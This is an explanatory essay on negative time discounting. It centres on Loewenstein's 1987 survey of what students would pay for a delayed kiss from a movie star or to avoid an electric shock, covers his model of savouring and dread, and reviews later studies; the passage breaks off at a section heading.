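# Loewenstein's kiss from a movie star and negative time discounting

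## The 1987 survey and the Anomalies column

Negative time discounting means giving an outcome, good or bad, more weight when it is further in the future. Much of the discussion of it goes back to a survey question in the economist George Loewenstein's *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption* (1987). He asked 30 undergraduates for the most they "would pay now" to obtain a kiss from the movie star of their choice, both immediately and after various delays. On average, they offered more for a kiss in three days than for an immediate one. They also offered more to avoid an electric shock ten years away than to avoid an immediate one.

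Loewenstein's explanation was that waiting can itself be pleasant or unpleasant. Savouring is the pleasure a person feels now from looking forward to a good outcome, and dread is the displeasure of expecting a bad one. A kiss in three days brings three days of savouring, while a shock in ten years brings ten years of dread.

Economists took an interest because their standard model of choice over time, discounted utility, predicts the opposite in both cases. In that model, a person multiplies the utility of an outcome (roughly, the satisfaction or suffering in it) by a factor that shrinks with delay. If the factor is δ per year, with δ below 1, an outcome with utility u that arrives in t years counts today for δ^t × u.

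Suppose δ is 0.9 and the kiss has a utility of 100. An immediate kiss counts for 100, a kiss in three days for 99.9, a kiss in one year for 90 and a kiss in ten years for about 35. For a shock with a utility of minus 100, the values are the same but negative, so a shock in ten years counts for about minus 35. For any δ below 1, someone who follows the model wants good things as soon as possible and bad things as late as possible.

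Economists use "time preference" to mean the weight people give to utility because of when it occurs. It is positive when earlier utility counts for more, which corresponds to a δ below 1. According to *Measuring Time Preferences*, by Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, almost all economists accepted the discounted utility model in the early 1980s. Loewenstein quotes a 1981 paper by Mancur Olson and Martin Bailey that called the case for positive time preference "absolutely compelling". But he thought counterexamples were easy to find. People put off a vacation and enjoy the wait, move a dental appointment to an earlier date, and keep an expensive bottle of champagne for years. He used the survey to try to measure this kind of behaviour.

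### The survey and its results

The students priced five outcomes: obtaining $4, avoiding a loss of $4, avoiding a loss of $1,000, avoiding a non-lethal electric shock of 110 volts (120 in the paper's appendix), and obtaining the kiss. Each student had to name 30 prices, one for each outcome at each of six dates from immediately to ten years away. Loewenstein told them to assume that every outcome was certain to happen on its date. All the payments and outcomes were hypothetical.

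The design sensibly made every payment due immediately, whatever the date of the outcome. Expecting to be much richer in ten years therefore gave a student no reason to bid more for the distant kiss.

The table gives the price of each delayed outcome as a multiple of the price of the same outcome without delay, averaged over the students. Standard errors for the kiss and the shock are in brackets.

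| Outcome | 3 hours | 24 hours | 3 days | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain $4 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Avoid losing $4 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Avoid losing $1,000 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Obtain the kiss | 1.30 (0.155) | 1.59 (0.280) | 1.78 (0.487) | 1.31 (0.295) | 0.64 (0.156) |
| Avoid the shock | 1.00 (0.015) | 0.99 (0.053) | 1.01 (0.11) | 1.23 (0.20) | 1.84 (about 0.4) |

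Discounted utility predicts that every row starts below 1 and falls from left to right, as the three money rows do. The value of the kiss rises with delays of up to three days, is still above its immediate value at a one-year delay, and falls below it only at ten years. The value of avoiding the shock stays the same for delays of up to three days and then rises.

What may be savouring appears at delays of hours and is gone by ten years, while dread appears only at one year and ten years. Loewenstein writes that students would pay slightly more to avoid a shock three hours to three days away than an immediate one, but his appendix gives 1.00, 0.99 and 1.01 for those delays, a negligible difference.

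He describes the money rows as normal, and they do move in the normal direction, but the size of the discounting is strange too. The students discounted $4 by about a quarter for a three-day wait. A constant discount factor that steep would leave essentially nothing after a year, yet they still offered 46% of the immediate price at one year, so no single δ fits that row.

Loewenstein suggests that people discount money more conventionally than kisses because they can save and borrow money but not kisses. Anyone with access to credit can turn a dollar due next year into a slightly smaller sum today, at the market rate of interest, so personal feelings about waiting should not affect the price of the delayed dollar.

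Loewenstein used the same reasoning to explain why earlier empirical work had not found negative discounting. In 1979 the economist Jerry Hausman had estimated discount rates from purchases of air conditioners, which differ in price and electricity use. But a buyer who can borrow should choose the machine with the lowest total cost at the going interest rate, however patient the buyer is. Other economists had tried to estimate discount rates from household saving, which also depends on expected income, future needs and many other factors. Loewenstein argued that neither kind of data isolates how people feel about waiting for a particular experience.

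### How much the numbers can bear

The preference for waiting is inferred from willingness to pay, the most a person says they would pay to obtain or avoid an outcome. No student in the survey chose between a kiss now and a kiss in three days, and none offered to pay for a delay. But a student who would pay $20 for the immediate kiss and $30 for the later one would presumably choose the later one.

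That is a reasonable step, but the prices people state don't always match their choices. In experiments with gambles, people choose gamble A over B and then state a higher price for B. Chicago Booth's *How Scrutiny and Iteration Made Behavioral Economics Better*, an essay by the economists Richard Thaler and Alex Imas, recounts how David Grether and Charles Plott set out to disprove this pattern but reproduced it.

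The figures in the table are means of individual ratios, and averaging ratios biases the result upwards. Suppose one student would pay $10 for the immediate kiss and $20 for the later one, while another would pay $20 for the immediate kiss and $10 for the later one. Together they would pay $30 for either date, but their ratios of later to immediate payment are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. A sample with no overall preference for delay could therefore still produce a figure above 1.

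A few extreme answers can also produce the whole result. If 27 of the 30 students had named the same price for both dates and the other three had offered nine times as much for the later kiss, the mean ratio would have been 1.8 and the standard error about 0.45, close to the 1.78 and 0.487 that Loewenstein reports for a three-day delay. The real answers may have looked quite different, but he gives no median for the kiss and no count of how many students preferred to wait, so readers cannot rule out this pattern from the published figures.

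The standard errors are large enough to matter even without this worry. The value for the three-day kiss is 0.78 above 1, which is 1.6 standard errors, short of the about two that researchers usually require. The shorter delays are more standard errors above 1, at 1.9 for three hours and 2.1 for 24 hours. The evidence that students liked some delay is a bit firmer than the evidence for three days in particular, although three days is the headline result.

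Students valued the three-day kiss 0.19 higher than the one-day kiss. Because the same students gave both answers, the standard error of this gap depends on how strongly the two sets of answers were correlated, which the paper does not report. The standard error would be smallest if the correlation were perfect, and even then it would be 0.487 minus 0.280, or about 0.21, which is larger than the gap.

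The result for the shock is about as uncertain as the result for the kiss. The figure is roughly two standard errors above 1 at ten years, and only a little more than one standard error above 1 at one year. Loewenstein headed this part of his paper "An illustrative study", which seems a fair description. Thirty students gave hypothetical answers that, on average, contradict the standard model in two places where one would intuitively expect them to. The survey is close to useless for measuring how much a delay adds to the value of a kiss.

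### Why a kiss

Loewenstein chose a kiss from a movie star because it is over quickly and people can easily imagine it beforehand. In his model of savouring and dread, those two qualities make delay attractive, since people lose little by postponing a brief pleasure and have plenty to look forward to. He chose the shock for the same two qualities.

Loewenstein also wanted to rule out two more mundane explanations for why someone might prefer to wait. One is what he calls the scarcity effect. A person may value raspberries more in January than in July simply because there are fewer of them in January, which isn't evidence of savouring. A kiss from a movie star is as scarce today as it is in three days, so scarcity does not seem to explain why someone would delay it.

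The other is the planning effect, and Loewenstein's reply to it is weaker. Some pleasures are better when people have time to prepare for them, as a good dinner is better after a skipped lunch. He concedes that a kiss might also benefit from preparation, such as gargling or moving to a dimly lit room. But he argues that one day would have been plenty for this, and students generally preferred three days to one.

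The argument is clever, but it rests entirely on the difference between 1.59 and 1.78. A planning effect would also produce the rest of the rise, from an immediate kiss to one in three hours and then to one in 24 hours, because students might reasonably want time to get ready. The kiss data alone therefore do not separate savouring from the wish to prepare.

The question about the shock is more useful. Preparation, if it does anything, should make a distant shock easier to bear, so people should pay less to avoid it. The students offered 1.84 times as much to avoid a shock in ten years as to avoid an immediate one, so the planning effect does not explain their answer. Loewenstein anticipated the objection that this was only a questionnaire answer by pointing to earlier experiments in which people waited for real shocks.

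### The Anomalies column

Two years later the subject reached a much wider audience of economists through "Anomalies", a regular feature that Thaler, then at Cornell University, wrote for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. The journal was new and was meant to be readable by economists in every field. In the preface to *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler and Imas, 2025), Thaler recalls that half of the members who answered an early American Economic Association survey said they read the column regularly.

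Thaler (1988) defined "anomaly" in an early column, *The Winner's Curse*. He wrote that economics differs from the other social sciences in its belief that people have stable, well-defined preferences and choose rationally in line with them, in markets that eventually clear. A result is an anomaly if economists find it difficult to "rationalize" on those terms, or can explain it only with implausible assumptions. He added that "difficult" and "implausible" are judgments, and invited readers who disagreed to send in their own explanations.

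In their column on choice over time, Loewenstein and Thaler (1989) disputed the idea that a person has one discount rate. Their abstract describes situations in which people do not appear to discount flows of money at the market rate of interest "or any other single discount rate". The rates researchers observe, both in and outside the laboratory, depend on several factors that should be irrelevant under discounted utility.

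How steeply people discount an outcome depends on its size. In the kiss survey, students offered 54% of the immediate price to avoid losing $4 in a year, and 91% to avoid losing $1,000. Discounting also depends on whether the outcome is a gain or a loss, with gains losing value faster than losses (the sign effect). The length of the delay matters too, as $4 lost a quarter of its value in three days but only about half in a year. Answers also vary with whether the question is about speeding an outcome up or putting it off and, more generally, with how the person asking frames the choice.

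Savouring and dread come last in that list. Loewenstein and Thaler say that observed discount rates also depend on "whether future benefits or costs induce savoring or dread", carefully limiting the claim to observed rates.

In the 1987 paper Loewenstein had distinguished discounting, a preference for earlier over later utility, from "devaluation", the fall in an outcome's present value as it is delayed, whatever the cause. An observer who ignores savouring and compares the price of a kiss today with the price of a kiss in three days will find that devaluation is negative. The person who named those prices may be as impatient for utility as anyone else, but gets some of the delayed kiss's utility early, through anticipation.

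Whether the kiss is an anomaly in Thaler's sense then depends on what one counts as implausible. It is quite sensible to enjoy looking forward to something and to arrange to have something to look forward to. The kiss contradicts a narrower assumption than rationality, that an outcome yields utility only when it arrives. An economist could drop that assumption and still hold that people choose rationally, and even that they have positive time preference, which is more or less what Loewenstein had proposed. Because this change is so natural, the kiss may be the easiest of the column's six findings for economists to accommodate, whereas a discount rate that changes with the wording of the question is harder to reconcile with the theory.

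### The columns re-examined

Thaler collected the columns in a book in 1992. More than thirty years later, Thaler and Imas reworked it, with a chapter called "Choosing Between Now and Later" based on the column with Loewenstein. They allowed no fact or theory from after the original column in the main body of each chapter, and added an update on later research to nearly every chapter. A Society of Professional Economists review of *The Winner's Curse* describes the older parts as almost exact repetitions of the columns.

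Thaler and Imas also repeated experiments. Surprising results are often wrong, and parts of psychology had been through a replication crisis in which well-known findings failed when other researchers repeated the work. Thaler and Imas report no sign of a similar problem in the book's topics. Where a chapter is built around a "focal" laboratory experiment, they repeated it with participants from Prolific, an online platform that recruits people for research. They posted the instructions and analyses on a public website so that readers can check them.

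Accounts differ on how many of the original studies they replicated. Imas said on the podcast Behavioral Grooves (2026) that they had replicated all of them. The written accounts are narrower. The Chicago Booth essay refers to "most of the major findings", and according to a summary of a talk the two men gave in October 2025, Markus' Academy's *Behavioral Economics Anomalies*, they replicated the main experiment of each chapter. The written accounts seem the better guide because they are more exact and consistent with each other.

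The Chicago Booth essay names hyperbolic discounting as the robust result on choice over time. In hyperbolic discounting, people discount steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones, and the $4 rows of the 1987 survey show this pattern. Replicating this pattern provides little evidence about whether people will pay extra to wait for a kiss, because the two findings are different departures from the standard model and one could easily hold without the other.

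The same essay offers a reason why so many of the anomalies have lasted: Thaler picked large effects. In one set of experiments, for example, sellers ask roughly twice what buyers will pay, where standard theory says the two prices should be about the same. A kiss worth 1.78 times as much after three days would be nearly as large an effect. But that estimate comes from 30 college students answering a hypothetical question, and its standard error is almost half a unit, so the true figure could be close to 1 or well above 2. Imas said on Behavioral Grooves that most of the original anomalies came from college students with low, sometimes hypothetical, stakes, and that the field has since had to show that they matter elsewhere.

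## Loewenstein's model of savouring and dread

In 1789 Jeremy Bentham counted the pleasures and pains of anticipation as part of utility. In 1905 the economist Herbert S. Jevons described how the pleasure of a coming holiday grows slowly at first and then "faster and faster, until it culminates on the eve of departure". Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) write in their review *Time Discounting and Time Preference* that Jevons and his father William thought people care only about how they feel now, and provide for the future because they enjoy looking forward to it. Loewenstein built anticipation into a model in which people also care about the future directly.

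### The formula

The model starts with a single pleasure that begins at date T, lasts for a time L, and gives a constant flow of utility, U(x), throughout. For a pain, U(x) is negative and everything else stays the same.

At each earlier moment t, the person also gets utility from looking forward. To find how much, Loewenstein adds up the utility that the pleasure will bring, gives less weight to the parts that are further away, and multiplies the total by a number α. The weight falls with distance at a rate δ, which is not the discount factor δ of the standard model. The flow of savouring at time t is then:

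(α/δ) × U(x) × (1 − e^(−δL)) × e^(−δ(T − t))

A longer or more intense pleasure produces more savouring, and savouring grows faster as the date approaches, as Jevons described. Loewenstein treats α as a property of the outcome that measures how vividly people can imagine it, and δ as a property of the person that measures "preoccupation with the future". Someone with a low δ savours or dreads even distant events.

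Finally, the person discounts both the savouring and the pleasure itself at an ordinary rate r, which is always positive. Loewenstein assumes that δ is larger than r, because most people take account of outcomes such as retirement long before they savour or dread them. Seen from today, the value of the pleasure is:

U(x) × [ α/(δ(δ − r)) × (e^(−rT) − e^(−δT)) × (1 − e^(−δL)) + (1/r) × e^(−rT) × (1 − e^(−rL)) ]

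The first term in the brackets is savouring and the second is the pleasure itself. If T is zero, there is no time to look forward, so the first term vanishes. If α is zero, the first term vanishes at every date, which leaves the standard model.

A person gains from putting the pleasure off if this value rises as T moves away from zero, which happens when:

(α/δ) × (1 − e^(−δL)) > 1 − e^(−rL)

The left side is the savouring gained from a short delay, and the right side is the value lost through that delay. For a very brief pleasure, the two sides are close to αL and rL, so the condition becomes α > r. For a permanent pleasure, both exponentials shrink to zero and the condition becomes α > δ, which is harder to meet because δ is larger than r.

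The difference arises because postponing a permanent pleasure by a day means losing a whole day of it, while postponing a kiss by a day only discounts it for another day. For the permanent pleasure, α > δ means that looking forward to it on the last evening is more enjoyable than having it. This is unlikely for most pleasures, so the model predicts that people will mostly delay fleeting ones.

### Fitting the kiss and the shock

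For a very brief outcome, L drops out of the comparison between dates. If utility is also proportional to money, the price of an outcome at delay T, as a multiple of its immediate price, is:

R(T) = e^(−rT) + (α/(δ − r)) × (e^(−rT) − e^(−δT))

The parameter values below are illustrative and do not come from Loewenstein's paper. Time is in days, and r is 0.0003 for both outcomes, which amounts to discounting by about 10% a year. For the kiss, α is 1.6 and δ is 2. For the shock, α is 0.0013 and δ is 0.0004. The table gives R(T), with the survey averages in brackets.

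| Outcome | 3 hours | 24 hours | 3 days | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiss | 1.18 (1.30) | 1.69 (1.59) | 1.80 (1.78) | 1.61 (1.31) | 0.60 (0.64) |
| Shock | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (0.99) | 1.00 (1.01) | 1.31 (1.23) | 1.66 (1.84) |

All ten values are within about one standard error of the survey averages. This is a weak test, because the model has five adjustable numbers to fit ten noisy averages. But it shows that one positive discount rate is compatible with both the kiss and the shock.

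The kiss gains so much from delay partly because it is brief. A three-day delay adds 80% to its value, but would add only about 6% to the value of an equally intense pleasure that lasted a week.

The value of δ differs by a factor of 5,000 between the two rows. Savouring halves with every eight hours of distance from the kiss (δ = 2), whereas dread takes nearly five years of distance to halve (δ = 0.0004). This is a problem because the same 30 students priced both outcomes, so if δ describes the person, it should be about the same in both rows.

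Changing only α between the kiss and the shock does not make the model fit the survey. Suppose δ is 0.0004 for both, and α for the kiss is high enough to make it worth 1.78 times as much in three days as immediately. A kiss in a year would then be worth about 85 times an immediate one. Suppose instead that δ is 2 for both, and α for the shock is high enough to match the survey at ten years. A shock in three days would then be about 5.5 times as bad as an immediate one, whereas the students treated the two as equal.

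The standard errors are too large for the exact factor to mean much. But a single δ cannot produce both savouring that peaks within days and dread that builds for years. Either δ depends on the outcome as well as the person, or some of the kiss result comes from something other than savouring, such as wanting time to prepare.

Loewenstein writes that people will always defer harms with lasting effects, such as the loss of a leg. In his model this follows only if α is below δ, but for the shock α is about three times δ. With those values, a person would rather suffer a permanent harm today than in a year.

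Some evidence also counts against the assumption that anticipation rises steadily. In *Temporal Profiles of Instant Utility During Anticipation, Event, and Recall*, Baucells and Bellezza (2016) asked 282 people to imagine getting a ticket for their favourite band's concert three months later, and to pick the graph that best described their excitement. Of these, 61% chose a U shape, with high excitement at the news, a dip, and a rise before the concert, while 27% chose a steady rise.

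They then surveyed 373 people who had signed up for an obstacle race. Among those in the first third of their wait, 88% rated their excitement at least 6 out of 7, compared with 70% in the middle third and 81% in the last. This pattern matches the graphs, although the survey compared different people at each stage rather than following the same people throughout. Loewenstein's model includes the final rise but not the initial excitement.

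### Bad outcomes and the dentist

For a bad outcome, R(T) measures how bad it looks from today. With the shock values above, the shock looks worse the longer it is delayed, up to about six years. After that, discounting outweighs the extra dread, and at about 18 years the shock looks no worse than an immediate one. Someone will therefore take the shock now unless they can put it off for more than about 18 years.

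Loewenstein used the model to explain how people schedule dental visits. They put off a visit as long as they can, but when a card arrives urging them to come, they ask for the first available appointment. Under discounted utility with positive time preference, they would ask for the last one. The explanation is neat, although the break-even date for a dental appointment would presumably have to be much less than 18 years away.

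Some later models make dread simpler. In one version, from Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, a coming loss causes the same amount of dread per unit of time however far away it is. If κ is that amount as a share of the loss, and r is again the discount rate, a loss at delay T is worse than an immediate one by the factor:

e^(−rT) + (κ/r) × (1 − e^(−rT))

This is Loewenstein's formula for a brief outcome with δ = 0 and α = κ. He ruled out this case by assuming that δ > r.

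If κ is below r, delay makes the loss seem milder, but less so than discounting alone would. Tannira and Bettencourt use this to explain the sign effect, in which people discount gains more steeply than losses. This explanation works only if dread is stronger than savouring, since equally strong savouring would slow the discounting of gains just as much. Frederick and colleagues think it "highly plausible" that dread is stronger. If κ is above r, any delay makes the loss worse, so the person takes it at once.

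Constant dread fits the shock answers about as well as fading dread does, with one fewer free parameter. With r as before and κ at 0.00068 per day, a shock delayed by three days is 1.00 times as bad as an immediate one, rising to 1.13 times at one year and 1.84 times at ten years. But under constant dread this multiple either always rises or always falls with delay, so there is no break-even date and the model cannot explain the dentist case.

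If savouring were constant, the value of the kiss would always rise or always fall with delay, so nobody would prefer a kiss in three days to both an immediate kiss and one in ten years. For a delay of a few days to be best, savouring must be weaker the further away the kiss is.

In Loewenstein's model, people facing something unpleasant either get it over with or wait as long as possible. Baucells and Bellezza add adaptation, the process of getting used to an event before it happens, so people may also choose a limited time to prepare. Their model predicts that people will want a small harm, such as a mild shock, to happen quickly, but will want time before a large one, such as surgery, provided that the drawbacks of waiting are not too great.

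### Repeated postponement

With the kiss values above, the best date is about four days away. When the fourth day comes, the person would again value a kiss in four days about 80% more than an immediate one. Loewenstein called this reverse time inconsistency because economists usually study the opposite kind, in which people plan to save but then spend.

Loewenstein saw examples of repeated delay in children who hoard their Halloween candy until it is stale and then throw it out, and in adults who keep putting off a vacation they say they desperately need. But he did not think most delays go on for ever, mainly because people can savour a kiss on Friday only if they believe it will happen then. Someone who has just broken one plan may not believe the next one, and then has nothing to savour and no reason to wait. Breaking the plan may also make it harder to savour other things. Many plans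 are also harder to change because they involve reservations or arrangements with others, and people can make side bets that penalise them for backing out.

The argument about belief depends on how quickly people lose faith in their own plans. Someone who has postponed the same vacation three times and still enjoys thinking about it has evidently lost little faith in the plan.

Kőszegi (2010), in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, defines a personal equilibrium as a plan that people would choose to carry out once they expect to do so. A plan to have the kiss on the fourth day therefore qualifies only if the person would go through with it when that day came. Kőszegi also shows that people may not follow their plans even when their preferences are the same in every period, because by the time they act, they have already had the pleasure of anticipation and no longer take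 it into account.

Loewenstein's model covers only outcomes that are certain, but anxiety and suspense depend on not knowing what will happen. Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, to include feelings people have before they learn the outcome. They showed that these feelings can also make people's choices inconsistent over time. In their model, anxious investors prefer safe assets, which, as Frederick and colleagues note, may help explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds.

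Whether a person ever stops postponing also depends on whether the gain from each new delay shrinks. Baucells and Bellezza point out that it never does in the 1987 model. In their own model, the gain shrinks the longer the person has been looking forward to the event, because the person has adapted to it, so even a small drawback to rescheduling eventually ends the delays.

Cosaert and Potoms (2024), in *Intertemporal Consumption with Anticipating, Remembering, and Experiencing Selves*, look for an internal mechanism that could keep people's plans stable. As an event approaches, less savouring remains, which tempts people to revise their plans. In their model, the weight people give to anticipation grows over time by exactly enough to cancel that temptation.

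Cosaert and Potoms tested the model on a year of quarterly spending by Spanish households. A version with anticipation and stable plans could account for about two-thirds of the data. So people can care about anticipation and still spend consistently, but the test does not establish that anyone's weights shift in this way. Cosaert and Potoms impose the exact cancellation to make plans stable, and it seems rather convenient.

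### Whether this is negative time preference

In the 1987 model, r stays positive and only devaluation turns negative. Frederick and colleagues similarly use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, and "time preference" only for preferences about when utility itself occurs. In their terms, the kiss involves negative time discounting with positive time preference.

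Loewenstein warned that researchers who ignore savouring and dread will underestimate discount rates, especially for brief, vivid outcomes and for short or moderate delays.

But the model assumes that r is positive, and the survey gives little support for this. The shock answers fit equally well if r is zero. They even fit with no dread and a constant negative rate of about 6% a year, which would make the shock 1.06 times as bad at one year and 1.84 times at ten. So we cannot tell from the prices alone whether people dread the shock or have a real preference for having pain sooner.

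The kiss is different because no constant negative rate can explain it. A rate that added 78% in three days would give the kiss an astronomical value within a year. The best evidence for a positive r is that the kiss loses value between one year and ten. That is open to doubt, because the student and the movie star would both be ten years older, and the student might care less about the kiss by then. Frederick and colleagues list changing tastes among the reasons for discounting other than time preference.

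### Whether it is a mistake

Some well-known departures from economic theory are errors by people's own standards. In one experiment, people judged that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, as many of them accept once they think about it. Frederick and colleagues argue that departures from discounted utility are different. When researchers point them out, people do not think they have made a mistake, "and probably have not made one!"

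In one study, people discounted $10 more steeply than $1,000, and the gap was wider when the same people judged both amounts in close succession. If they had thought the gap was an error, they would presumably have narrowed it. In another study, people preferred wages that rose over time to wages that fell, even after the researchers explained that the falling wages would let them spend more in every year.

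Neither study involved savouring a kiss or dreading a shock, and people can stand by a choice that is bad for them. Still, the argument that people are mistaken to delay the kiss is weak, because three days of savouring it are a real benefit.

Repeated postponement is harder to defend than a single delay. The child with the stale Halloween candy enjoyed looking forward to it, but only because the child falsely believed the candy would be eaten, when it ended up in the bin. Waiting three days for a kiss involves no false belief, as long as the person goes through with it on the third day.

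## Later surveys of delayed pleasures and pains

### Hamster cages and French dinners

In the same 1987 paper, Loewenstein described two more questionnaires, each with 37 respondents. In one, he asked respondents for the lowest payment they would accept to spend three hours cleaning 100 hamster cages in a university animal laboratory. He told them they would be paid immediately, no matter when they did the work. On average, they wanted $30 to do it within a week and $37 to do it in a year.

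Discounted utility with positive time preference predicts that respondents would ask for less money for the later date, but only two did. The average price rose by 23%, about as much as the price of avoiding a shock rose with a one-year delay. Dread may be the reason, but three hours of cleaning hamster cages is only mildly unpleasant. Respondents may also have charged extra for committing so far ahead, since they could not know what else they would have to do that week.

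The other questionnaire was about dinner on three successive weekends. The undergraduates chose between A and B, and then between C and D.

| Option | This weekend | Next weekend | Two weekends from now | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | French restaurant | Home | Home | 16% |
| B | Home | French restaurant | Home | 84% |
| C | French restaurant | Home | Lobster dinner | 57% |
| D | Home | French restaurant | Lobster dinner | 43% |

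Most students put off the French dinner when it was the only treat, which conflicts with positive time preference. But most chose to have it right away when a lobster dinner was coming in the third week. Discounted utility cannot explain both majority choices, whatever the discount factor.

In that model, the value of a plan is the sum of the discounted utilities of its parts. Let F be the utility of the French dinner, H the utility of a meal at home and δ the weekly discount factor. A is worth (1 − δ) × (F − H) more than B, and C is worth the same amount more than D because the lobster dinner adds equally to both. So anyone who prefers B to A should prefer D to C, even if δ is above 1. Economists call this assumption independence. At least 15 of the 37 students must have broken it by choosing both B and C.

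Adding savouring alone does not solve the problem, because the students would savour the lobster dinner under both C and D. Loewenstein also had to assume that extra pleasure counts for less when a person is already enjoying a lot at that moment. The second weekend is already pleasant because the students are savouring the lobster dinner, which is close by then, so the French dinner counts for more in the first weekend.

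### Sequences as a rival explanation

Loewenstein and Prelec (1991), in *Negative Time Preference*, explained the dinners differently. They argued that people judge a series of events as a whole. People like a series to improve, and they like its good events to be spread out. One reason to like improvement is savouring, since the best comes last. Another is that people get used to what they have and dislike falling below it.

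Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, turned this into a formula. They compare each plan with an imaginary one that spreads the same total utility evenly. After each weekend, they take the utility that the even plan would have delivered so far and subtract what the real plan has delivered. The sum of these gaps measures improvement. The sum of their sizes, ignoring plus and minus signs, measures unevenness. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a plan is:

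total utility + b × improvement − s × unevenness

Here b is how much a person likes improvement, and s is how much they dislike unevenness. If a meal at home is worth 0, the French dinner 1 and the lobster dinner 2, the four plans score as follows.

| Option | Improvement | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.67 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 2 |

B beats A for anyone with positive b and s. C beats D if s is greater than b, so a person who cares more about spreading treats out than about improvement will choose both B and C, as many students did.

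Another possibility was that the students were reacting to the change from one weekend to the next. To test this, Loewenstein and Prelec inserted extra weekends at home between the dinners and asked 51 visitors to a Chicago science museum to choose. When the French dinner was the only treat, 88% delayed it, but only about half did when a lobster dinner followed. The pattern therefore does not depend on having the dinners on adjacent weekends.

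A survey of 95 Harvard undergraduates is harder to reconcile with savouring. Most of them preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one, and 80% of those who did wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when they chose the order of two dinners, one French and one Greek, with the first in one month and the second in two, 57% put the French dinner second. Loewenstein and Prelec found the same pattern when they replaced the Greek dinner with a dinner at home, even though most people eat at home on most nights anyway.

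The French dinner should be just as enjoyable to look forward to in all of these versions, so savouring does not explain why many more people delay it when the question also mentions another meal. The 84% in Loewenstein's earlier questionnaire is probably due in good part to his listing a meal for every weekend.

People also have to see the events as belonging together. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 museum visitors to schedule one weekend with friends and one with an "irritating, abrasive" aunt who cooks badly. When the visits were a week apart, 90% put the aunt first. When one was this weekend and the other was 26 weeks away, only 52% did. When the visits were 26 and 27 weeks away, 83% did. If people had a constant weekly preference for getting the aunt over with, it would be stronger over 26 weeks than over one. At least 10 of the 48 visitors gave a set of answers that no constant discount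 rate can produce.

This account is a serious alternative to savouring as an explanation for the restaurant dinners, but it does little to explain the kiss, because students priced the kiss as a separate event at each date. Loewenstein and Prelec accept that getting used to things does not obviously apply to single events, and they still use savouring and dread to explain why people delay or hurry them.

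### Which losses people want to get over with

Loewenstein and Prelec thought that more people hurry bad outcomes than delay good ones. In one study they cite, non-smokers said how much they would have to be paid now to smoke a pack of cigarettes at various dates. The later the date, the more money they asked for.

This pattern does not hold for all bad outcomes. In *Feelings of dread and intertemporal choice*, Harris (2012) found that most people wanted to postpone losing money but were divided over pain and embarrassment. She also found that people chose a harm now over a later one, but switched to the later one when both dates were in the future. Loewenstein's model allows for this switch, because discounting outweighs the extra dread once both harms are distant enough.

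People usually want to postpone paying, but small money losses seem to be an exception. The marketing researcher David Hardisty and the psychologist Elke Weber, with Kirstin Appelt, asked US residents to imagine that a tax error had left them owing either $10 or $10,000. They could pay now or pay a different amount in a year. In the $10 group, 78% showed zero or negative discounting, compared with 23% in the $10,000 group. Among people who imagined receiving money instead, 2% did so for each amount. The average person in the $10 group found paying $10 now as bad as paying $9.42 in a year.

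The three researchers suggest that people want to be done with a bill. Someone who pays $10 at once, for example, may just not want to have to remember it for a year. They suggest this wish is worth roughly the same amount whatever the size of the bill, so it affects a choice about $10 much more than one about $10,000. Loewenstein's dread, by contrast, grows in proportion to the harm.

The gap between gains and losses extends beyond tax bills. Barile and colleagues (2018) studied choices about money, health and the environment, and found negative discounting in 2% to 9% of choices about gains and 25% to 59% of choices about losses.

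### The kiss again

Hardisty and Weber also asked about the kiss in a study with Shane Frederick, who co-wrote the 2002 review of time discounting. At a Harvard laboratory, they asked 103 people, about half of them students, for the most they would pay for a kiss from their favourite movie star that night and for one three days later. Only six offered more for the later kiss, and one person gave pleasurable anticipation as the reason.

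The comparison with the 1987 survey is inexact because a kiss tonight already involves a few hours of waiting, which was enough to make the kiss more valuable in 1987. The gap in value between the two dates should therefore be smaller. Even so, if savouring a kiss were common, more than six people should have preferred the later date. These six could still have produced an average like Loewenstein's, but each would have had to offer about 14 times as much for the later kiss if everyone else had offered the same for both dates.

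The three researchers had more success with dread. They asked 56 Michigan undergraduates whether they would rather eat nine mealworms today or nine next week, and about two-thirds chose today. More than half of that group would still choose today if waiting meant eating only eight. So at least a third of the students would eat an extra mealworm to avoid the wait.

They then asked a larger sample about 20 events, including the kiss and a series of shocks, and kept answers from the 169 people who passed an attention check. Each participant chose to have an event immediately or after a delay, or said that they did not mind. The delay ranged from three days to five years, depending on the group. Participants also rated the event and the wait for it from −100 to 100. The timing scores in the table run from −1 (everyone wanted the event later) to 1 (everyone wanted it immediately).

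| Event | Waiting for it | The event itself | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free five-day vacation | 28 | 75 | 0.19 |
| Restaurant meal | 28 | 59 | 0.29 |
| Kiss from a movie star | 22 | 46 | 0.32 |
| $50 cheque | 13 | 66 | 0.78 |
| Lottery win | 6 | 83 | 0.79 |
| $50 fine | −27 | −39 | 0.02 |
| Painful dental procedure | −53 | −63 | 0.18 |
| Twenty electric shocks | −58 | −66 | 0.13 |
| Loss of a leg | −63 | −86 | −0.56 |

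People expected to enjoy waiting for the kiss, but on average they still leaned towards having it immediately, as they did with the shocks and the dental procedure. Although they dreaded losing a leg more than anything else on the list, they firmly preferred to delay it, which fits Loewenstein's claim that people defer lasting harms.

Savouring seemed to influence people's choices, though it rarely decided them. For all 20 events, people who found the wait more pleasant, or less unpleasant, were more inclined to delay the event, after allowing for how good or bad they thought it would be. This is some of the best survey evidence for Loewenstein's mechanism. But people chose the timing before they rated the wait, so some may have adjusted their ratings to justify their choices. Harris had people rate their dread of electric shocks and found that the ratings did not predict their choices.

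### Why waiting is worse for bad events

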